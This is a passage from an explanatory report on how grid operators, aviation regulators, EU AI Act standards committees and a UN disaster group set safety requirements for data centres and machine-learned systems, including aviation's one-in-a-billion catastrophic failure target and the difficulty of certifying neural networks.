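PJM's proposal would apply more widely than the Texas rule because it includes existing sites, which would have a year to comply. PJM wants it to take effect on 16 January 2027. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) says the proposed rules would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 loss if data centres had been following them. The Texas rule may also be adopted elsewhere. According to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*, a NERC white paper recommended it as a baseline for requirements across NERC's territory.

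### Why the engineers had leverage

Unlike a fire department dealing with driverless cars, a grid operator can withhold or cut off a service that the company needs. In Texas, a site that fails to ride through a disturbance has 90 days from ERCOT's request to find the cause, another 90 to produce a plan, and normally 180 to carry it out. The site faces no immediate fine, but ERCOT can disconnect it if it poses an imminent risk to the grid. Disconnection is a far greater threat to a company with billions of dollars of chips on site than California's $10,000 fines are to a driverless-taxi company.

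The engineers could also state their requirement in volts and seconds and check it where the site connects to the grid, without having to inspect the company's software or trust its certificate. Developers had some reason to welcome this precision because, according to Gravois, the industry had been asking for specific criteria it could design to.

Grid operators have less leverage once a site is running, because shutting it down would hurt its customers. A state that wants investment may also hesitate to drive developers elsewhere. Google told ERCOT that the rule might make it impossible to connect new sites viably. David Souder, who directs system operations at PJM, said that "you really need these requirements in place before the load comes on the system". PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites, and its attempt to bring them under the new rules will be harder than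 setting conditions for new sites.

Cooper (2026), whose company sells ride-through equipment, reports in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the first sites built to the Texas standard were only about to start operating in November 2026. Nobody has yet published evidence of how such a site behaves in a real fault. That evidence should arrive fairly soon because faults on power lines are routine, although losing thousands of megawatts is uncommon. Each fault near a new site will test whether it stays connected, but only a fault that reaches many sites at once can show whether they still disconnect together.

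## Standards committees in aviation, European AI law and disaster management

Aviation has moved more slowly than the Texas grid operator, which took about three years to respond to repeated disconnections with a binding rule. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019, and its main standard on machine learning was still a draft in October 2026.

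Members of a standards committee usually take part on their employers' time. They circulate drafts, answer objections and vote, often more than once. The first ballot on the aviation draft drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Discussing each for ten minutes would take 300 hours. But an expert who gets a scenario into the final text may influence a whole industry for decades.

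A standard's influence depends on who backs it. Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft until it meets their requirements. European AI law gives a legal advantage to developers who follow standards, while a United Nations group on natural disasters could only offer advice.

### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

For each function of an aircraft, its maker's engineers first ask what harm would result if the function failed or misbehaved, and then how rare that must be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, divides failures into five classes.

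| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew that may be unable to cope, or a few people seriously injured or killed | About 1 in 10 million |
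| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from rough arithmetic that British regulators did for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and its successors. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

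accident rate × share caused by systems ÷ number of catastrophic failures = 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it because aircraft built this way have proved acceptably safe in service. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each flew 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they would fly 75 million hours in total, and a failure whose probability was exactly at the limit would have about a 7% chance of happening at least once.

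The FAA does not let a manufacturer dismiss a failure by calculating a tiny probability if experience shows that the failure can happen. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

### Dividing the target among components

A catastrophe must therefore take at least two failures. Suppose an aircraft would crash only if a pump failed while its backup was already broken and nobody had noticed. Using figures from the FAA's guidance:

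pump failures per hour × chance that the backup is already broken = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

If the pump failed ten times as often, the chance of a broken backup would have to fall to one in 10,000, which the manufacturer could achieve with more frequent inspections. Suppose the backup fails once in 100,000 hours on average. Inspecting it every 100 hours keeps the chance that it is broken to at most about one in 1,000, and inspecting it every ten hours keeps the chance below about one in 10,000. The target for the whole aircraft is now a failure rate for the pump and an inspection interval for the backup, both of which engineers can check.

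Multiplying the probabilities works only if the two failures are independent. If a leak disabled both pumps once in 100 million hours, that leak alone would exceed the limit tenfold. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to search for common causes such as fire, lightning, bird strikes and maintenance errors. If a manufacturer cannot show that failures are independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure, which must not be catastrophic, however improbable it is.

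Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco had a shared weakness of this kind, which was their reliance on prompt remote assistance. Under aviation's approach, Waymo would have had to assume that this assistance could fail on any trip and show what its cars would then do.

### Treating a rare condition as certain

Aviation also has a useful way of dealing with rare weather. When engineers calculate the risk of a failure, they usually assume that any specific condition the aircraft is meant to handle is present, giving it a probability of 1.

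The FAA treats ordinary icing as certain but accepts lower probabilities for some other conditions. A manufacturer may assume that icing from unusually large droplets occurs once in 100 flight hours, and that the strongest gusts in the design rules occur once in 100,000. The FAA has no accepted figure for air colder than −70°C, so a manufacturer must either justify its own or treat such cold as certain.

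The same approach would change the failure rate a company reports for a driverless car. Suppose one trip in 100,000 meets a blackout, and the car fails in one blackout out of ten. Averaged over all trips, the car's failure rate from blackouts is one in a million, which is the figure Wiesbrock's proportional sampling leads to. If the company has to assume a blackout, the rate is one in ten, and this is the figure a fire officer needs.

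The FAA applies similar reasoning to a failure that matters only during one phase of a flight, such as landing. The manufacturer has to meet the limit for that phase and may not average the risk over hours of cruising.

Aviation standards don't cover every conceivable disaster, though. Manufacturers have to consider outside conditions only up to the severity that existing standards and precedents set, which leaves out a storm worse than any the rules describe. They also don't have to consider a single failure combined with an extremely remote condition. These limits are open to the same objection as the operating conditions a driverless-car company declares, but in aviation the regulator sets or approves them.

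The FAA exempts certain escape equipment and emergency lighting from probability calculations because it found evacuations too varied to define scenarios that a manufacturer could calculate. It instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. An earthquake in a city is more like an evacuation than like a pump failure. A regulator could follow the FAA's example by requiring every driverless car to leave a traffic lane within a set time without outside help, whatever the cause of the emergency.

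If a safety argument depends on the crew noticing a problem and responding in time, the manufacturer should also consult pilots, flight attendants, maintenance staff and specialists in human behaviour. In complicated cases, it may also need to test the response in a simulator. The FAA does not think anyone can yet put a reliable probability on human error, so the process relies on these people's judgement instead of a formula.

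### Why a trained model does not fit

Aviation standards deliberately assign no failure probability to conventional software, because failure rates suit parts that break or wear out, and software does neither. The standards instead regulate how people develop software, with stricter procedures where an error could do more harm. Level A, the strictest, is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, while levels B, C and D are for hazardous, major and minor failures respectively. At the stricter levels, developers trace code to written requirements and measure how much of the code's structure their tests have exercised.

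Neither check works on a neural network, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Nobody can trace an individual numerical weight to a requirement. Measuring how much of the network the tests exercise is also pointless, because every input activates all the neurons to some degree and a single test can therefore score 100%.

Giving the network a failure rate, as if it were a pump, creates another problem. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a fixed model always gives the same answer to the same input. Its errors are therefore systematic, and how often it fails depends on how often it meets the inputs it gets wrong:

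failure probability = total probability of all the inputs that the model gets wrong

A model could be safe at one airport and unsafe at a foggier one. A pump's failure rate can also vary with conditions, but engineers usually understand why. Testing alone can't establish safety at the catastrophic level, because it would take three billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

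Less demanding targets are easier to pass down to a model. Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, gives the example of a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure, because the pilots are still looking out of the window. The safety analysis allows missed signs to disable the warning on four flights in 10,000. Since an aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, Pai halves this to two missed signs in 10,000, or one in 5,000.

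A camera supplies 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign only after detecting it in a minimum number of them. Suppose the minimum is six and the model misses the sign in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the system will overlook a sign about once in 20,000 encounters, which is well within the target.

But if snow half covers one sign in 1,000 and the model misses those signs in all 12 images, the system will overlook more than one sign in 1,000, at least five times the limit. Taking more pictures won't help if they all show the same snow. The minimum and the miss rates are invented, but the example illustrates why a rare condition can ruin a safety calculation that looks sound on ordinary days.

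### Proving that a network is correct

Since no finite set of tests can cover every input, researchers have tried to prove that neural networks behave correctly. In an early success, a program proved ten safety properties of small networks designed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. But *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that such proofs become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, and modern networks are far larger.

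*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) avoids the difficulty in a special case. Engineers had already calculated the correct collision-avoidance advice for a vast range of situations, but the resulting table was too big for an aircraft's computer. Even a heavily reduced version exceeded 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has about 0.5. A neural network can store an approximation of the table in much less space, but a wrong answer might steer one aircraft towards another.

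The researchers trained a network to imitate the table, checked its answer for every entry, and put the entries it got wrong into a small second table of exceptions. In flight, the system would use the second table for those exceptions and the network for everything else. The best networks matched at least 97% of the original entries, and the network and exceptions together matched all of them. For advice on turning left or right, the two together were almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table.

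This is an elegant solution to a storage problem, but the tests used simplified versions of the collision-avoidance system, and checking every entry doesn't automatically cover the situations between entries. The method also requires knowing the correct answer for every situation in advance, and nobody has a table of those answers for a driverless car in a blackout or a chatbot talking to a suicidal user.

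### What the aviation committee will allow

SAE and EUROCAE's committee first set out where existing standards fell short, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). It then started on a standard for developing machine-learned components. Aircraft makers already use one development cycle, and the draft adds a second that covers data, training and model checks. Developers would have to show that the data suit the intended operating conditions and that the finished model behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer.

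The draft protects against catastrophe mainly by limiting where manufacturers may use it. They must first assess what would happen if the function failed. If that assessment puts the learned component at level A or B, they cannot use the standard. The first edition also excludes models that continue to learn in service and covers only supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answers during training.

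According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee had not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B. The lack of agreement errs on the side of safety, because in aviation a function stays off the aircraft until there is an accepted way to show that it is safe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also planned to refuse learned components at those levels at first.

EASA wants general guidance before going further, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. An early application, from the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, is a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. It is a level D function, and the pilot can ignore the recommendation. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence the company would have to provide about the network's design, training data and test results.

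The FAA also objects that the committee's draft focuses too much on how a company develops a model and too little on the finished model. It wants developers to set requirements for the finished model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs. The objection is reasonable, because a company could follow every step of a careful process and still produce a model that misses snow-covered signs.

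In June 2026, EASA (2026) published further draft guidance that also explores "advanced automation", where the responsible person may be elsewhere or absent altogether. For a regional conference that September, EASA (2026) listed questions that authorities could put to applicants, including whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". The list explicitly includes rare conditions, but it doesn't set how many conditions to test or what result would be good enough.

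The committee's leaders mostly work for the industry. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists chairs from Airbus and the electronics company Thales, and a secretary from the equipment maker Simmonds Precision Products. Regulators and universities also contribute. Manufacturers know the most about building aircraft systems, so it makes sense to include them, but they also have an interest in rules they can afford to follow.

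The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, said in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. It also warned that an AI system might stop answering or invent a solution at the edge of its intended conditions. EASA's limits on critical uses and on learning in service are consistent with these views, but nothing in the article shows that they came from the pilots. The association's concerns extend beyond safety, as it also wants payment for data that pilots generate.

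### Europe's AI Act waits for its standards

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, reaches most of aviation indirectly. Article 108 amends EU aviation law, and EASA is translating the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into aviation's own rules. EASA proposed a general set of specifications in November 2025. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular fields, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The regulations that EASA may have to amend range from pilot licensing to airports.

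EASA worried that the SAE and EUROCAE standard would arrive too late to support this work. In August 2025, the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE now aims for 31 December 2026, with supporting documents to follow in 2027.

The EU AI Act directly covers AI used in much of the infrastructure that people depend on in a disaster. It treats a system as high-risk if its developer intends it as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One example is a system that monitors water pressure. The developer must look for foreseeable risks, including those from unintended uses that could be expected from ordinary human behaviour. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in its surroundings.

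These duties give an engineer much the same difficulty as a fire officer's "Get out of our way". Suppose a storm cuts off a third of the sensors that supply a water-pressure monitor. The Act doesn't specify how accurate the monitor must remain, how long it must keep working, or whether losing a third is the right test.

The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to fill in such details. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, is writing standards on subjects including risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness. A standard becomes harmonised when the Commission accepts it and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a developer who follows the standard complies with the duties it covers. Developers may prove compliance in another way, but they don't get this presumption.

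If the robustness standard doesn't cover losing sensors in a storm, a developer can follow it, give storms little thought, and still benefit from the presumption of conformity. An expert who wants this scenario included has to persuade the committee before the text is final.

National standards bodies appoint delegates to the committee and vote on its standards. Organisations representing consumers, workers and small businesses can take part but cannot vote on the final text. A grid engineer or emergency manager can join through a national body if an employer will pay for their time. But the same general standards have to cover both recruitment software and water supplies, so they are more likely to describe how a developer should choose its tests than to specify a scenario such as a storm. Someone will still have to supply the scenarios for each industry.

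The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but they were still unfinished that November. The delay became a reason to postpone the Act's duties for these high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as electricity supply, and legislators took up the change in 2026. Companies had a fair complaint, since they could hardly follow standards that did not exist. In aviation, by contrast, a late standard keeps a learned component off the aircraft.

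In the meantime, operators of power stations and waterworks can follow guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control industrial equipment. US cyber agencies and their counterparts in several allied countries issued it jointly in December 2025. It advises operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it for a given task, test it, keep it under human oversight and make sure the plant can fail safely.

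The guidance is not binding, and it is written mainly for the operators who buy AI rather than for its developers. But buyers can make it a requirement by writing it into a contract. For example, a waterworks could refuse to pay for a control system until the supplier shows that staff can run the plant with the AI switched off. This could work faster than a standard if the buyer is important enough to the supplier and has engineers who know what to ask for.

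### A disaster group with no power over developers

In December 2020, the UN's telecommunication agency, the ITU, set up a focus group on AI for natural disaster management with the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme. The group brought AI researchers together with specialists in hazards such as floods, earthquakes, landslides and wildfires to work on how to collect data, build models and communicate warnings.

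People from outside the ITU's membership could take part, which lowered one barrier that keeps emergency managers off other committees. The group also organised much of its work by hazard, so a flood specialist could discuss missing river gauges with others who understood the problem, without first having to explain it to a general AI committee.

The group's weakness was that a developer could ignore all its reports without losing a permit or a legal presumption. An ITU focus group prepares reports for one of the ITU's permanent study groups, which may use them in writing formal recommendations. Even those recommendations are voluntary unless a country puts them into law.

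In 2024, the three agencies, joined by the Universal Postal Union and the UN's climate change secretariat, continued the work through the Global Initiative on Resilience to Natural Hazards through AI Solutions. The initiative can spread knowledge and support projects, but it has no more power to bind developers than the focus group had.

A product test that cites one of the group's reports would be convincing evidence of the group's influence, as would a government contract that requires a supplier to follow one. But developers don't have to disclose whether they used such advice.

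Advice can still influence developers who want something from the people giving it. Google adopted the US National Hurricane Center's rules for measuring forecast errors, although no law required it to. A UN body could similarly publish a shared test for flood warnings, along with each system's results. Developers with good results would want to advertise them, and governments choosing a warning system could ask developers who had not taken part why they hadn't.

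### What a seat on a committee costs

An expert who spends one day a week on a standard for seven years does about 1.4 years of full-time work. Airbus can lend an engineer for that long, but a fire department would struggle to spare an officer. The officer would also have to learn the committee's language, and colleagues might have to respond to several disasters before the standard was published.

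Reaching agreement is slow even when a regulator is in charge. In 2010, an advisory group recommended changes to the FAA's rules on assessing aircraft systems. The agency used those recommendations to prepare guidance that it issued in 2024 with a binding rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024). An AI standard that took 14 years would probably describe technology no longer in use. Requirements that depend less on the technology would last longer. The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours has lasted since Concorde because it specifies the harm to prevent and leaves the method to engineers.

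Committees that work by consensus also tend to drop whatever their members cannot agree on. When many members are manufacturers, an expensive test for a rare storm is an obvious candidate. But companies are more likely to accept a requirement they helped to write, and their engineers can point out when a proposed test is impossible or measures the wrong thing.

The benefit of all this effort is that a scenario written into a standard accepted by both American and European regulators would reach far more products than one that a city negotiated with a single company. Both already accept the main standard for conventional aircraft software, so it affects manufacturers on two continents. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, want a shared standard for machine learning too, because otherwise companies may have to prove the same system safe twice.

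Experts who cannot spare years for committee work can comment on drafts instead. EUROCAE opened its draft to comments for 45 days in 2025, and EASA allowed ten weeks for comments on its 2026 guidance. An emergency manager could submit a description of a blackout and a proposed test after a few days' work. But a committee with 1,800 comments to answer can easily reject one whose author is not there to defend it.
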